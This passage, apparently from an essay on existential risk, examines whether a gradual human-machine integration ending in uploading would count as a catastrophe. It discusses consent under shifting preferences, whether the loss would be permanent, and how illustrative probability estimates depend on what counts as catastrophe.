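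People would face this choice repeatedly as they integrated with machines. The table gives hypothetical scores for how good Joan thinks each form of life would be, and her preferences change after every upgrade.

| When Joan judges | Fully human | One upgrade | Two upgrades | Upload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any upgrade | 10 | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| After one upgrade | 9 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| After two upgrades | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

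Suppose a woman becomes an upload through a series of small upgrades. Each one looks slightly better to her than staying as she is, so she takes it. If someone had offered to upload her at the start, she would have refused, because she would have rated life as an upload a 2 and the life she had then a 10. She consented to each upgrade based on her preferences at the time, but she never consented to being uploaded while she still had her original preferences.

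The last Joan may still be right and the first Joan wrong. Education changes people's preferences too, and a woman who has learned to love opera needn't defer to her younger self, who disliked it. Bostrom hopes that our values will improve, or at least avoid corruption, as our powers grow. To tell improvement from corruption, we would have to judge the change by some set of values, and the result may depend on whether we use the earlier or the later ones. The way the change happens could help us decide. If Joan came to prefer uploading after reading about it and thinking it over, the change would deserve more respect than if it were a side effect of a memory chip.

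Consent can also go wrong when preferences stay fixed. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it wants, and warns that people might unanimously pick one that is dismally flawed. Competition makes the problem worse. In the earlier game, Joan and Mark each agreed to get an implant, though both would have voted for a ban. Joan's consent shows that she preferred the implant to falling behind, but not that she preferred a world in which everyone had one. Her grandchildren, whose schools assume that every pupil has an implant, will not have chosen that world.

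### Whether it would last

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and the loss of biological humans might not be. Successors could keep human cells, genomes and detailed records of how people lived, and use them to bring humans back. Flourishing successors would be the most likely to want to, out of curiosity or affection. The loss of the species would therefore be easiest to reverse in the outcome that only the species standard condemns outright. A follower of Cohen might object that new humans raised by machines would be a replica of what was lost. They would have human bodies, but they would not have inherited the habits, stories and grudges that connect each human generation to the one before.

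The joyless workers would find it harder to change course. If selection produced them, any worker who took up dancing would be outcompeted by those who did not, so small recoveries wouldn't last. Unconscious machines wouldn't suffer from their condition or feel a wish to change it. They might still create conscious beings if somebody had left them instructions to do so and those instructions had survived selection.

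Bostrom requires only that nobody could feasibly fix the flaw, and Greaves explains why requiring certainty would be too strict. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, and argues that it should still count as an existential catastrophe because that chance is so small. But small chances add up if they recur. If joyless workers had an independent 1% chance of recovery every century, the chance that they never recovered would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after ten thousand years, and about 0.004% after a hundred thousand. For the loss to be permanent, the chance of recovery has to shrink over time, or something has to keep blocking recovery. Constant competition or a singleton that had adopted the wrong values might do that.

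It is also hard to say when a gradual catastrophe would take place. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to remove, and people find out only later. She thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, although most people still had hope at the time. If integration ends badly, the catastrophe might similarly date from the moment when nobody could stop the process any longer. Billions of ordinary humans might be alive that day and notice nothing unusual.

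### How likely it is, and what integration might prevent

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the probability that human-machine integration will cause an existential catastrophe. Most quoted estimates of existential risk cover all causes together. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the subject, and that they inevitably relied on subjective judgment. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six and breaks it down by cause, but he does not list integration separately. The closest categories are unforeseen risks from human activity (about 1 in 30) and other risks from human activity (about 1 in 50), and both include much else.

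Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly treat Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it includes catastrophes that people survive. Torres makes the same mistake, citing Ord when giving a range of roughly 16% to 30% for human extinction this century. Torres also cites a forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 1%. We can't learn much about integration from these forecasts, because it could easily take longer than a century.

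For an estimate of this risk to be useful, forecasters would have to state which outcomes they counted as catastrophes, because two who agreed about every fact could still publish very different numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that integration will eventually leave no biological humans. If it does, suppose the successors have a 60% chance of flourishing, a 15% chance of being joyless and a 25% chance of being unconscious. The risk of existential catastrophe is then 10% if the end of the human species counts as one in itself, but only 4% for someone who welcomes flourishing successors.

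Integration could also lower other risks. People in artificial bodies couldn't catch biological viruses, and some might survive a nuclear winter if they needed electricity instead of food. Bernal expected mechanised people to be better suited to space, and Bostrom notes that once there are many self-sustaining colonies, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone. If integration made people more intelligent, they might foresee dangers sooner and cooperate better to avoid them. Merging might also prevent the conflict between humans and AI that Altman fears.

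Some of these benefits come with new dangers. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) describes existential risk as the product of hazard (an external source of danger), vulnerability (a weakness in human systems) and exposure (the extent to which the two come into contact). Artificial bodies would make people less vulnerable to germs, but if eight billion people used the same brain implant, a faulty update could reach all of them within hours. Greater intelligence could also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that some technologies might destroy a civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination.

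Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than integration is 16%, and integration would cut it to 12% but add a separate 3% risk. The total would be 1 − 0.88 × 0.97, or about 14.6%, slightly lower than without integration. If integration added a 10% risk instead, the total would be about 21%. Someone who counts flourishing successors as a catastrophe may arrive at 21% and someone who welcomes them at 14.6%, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.
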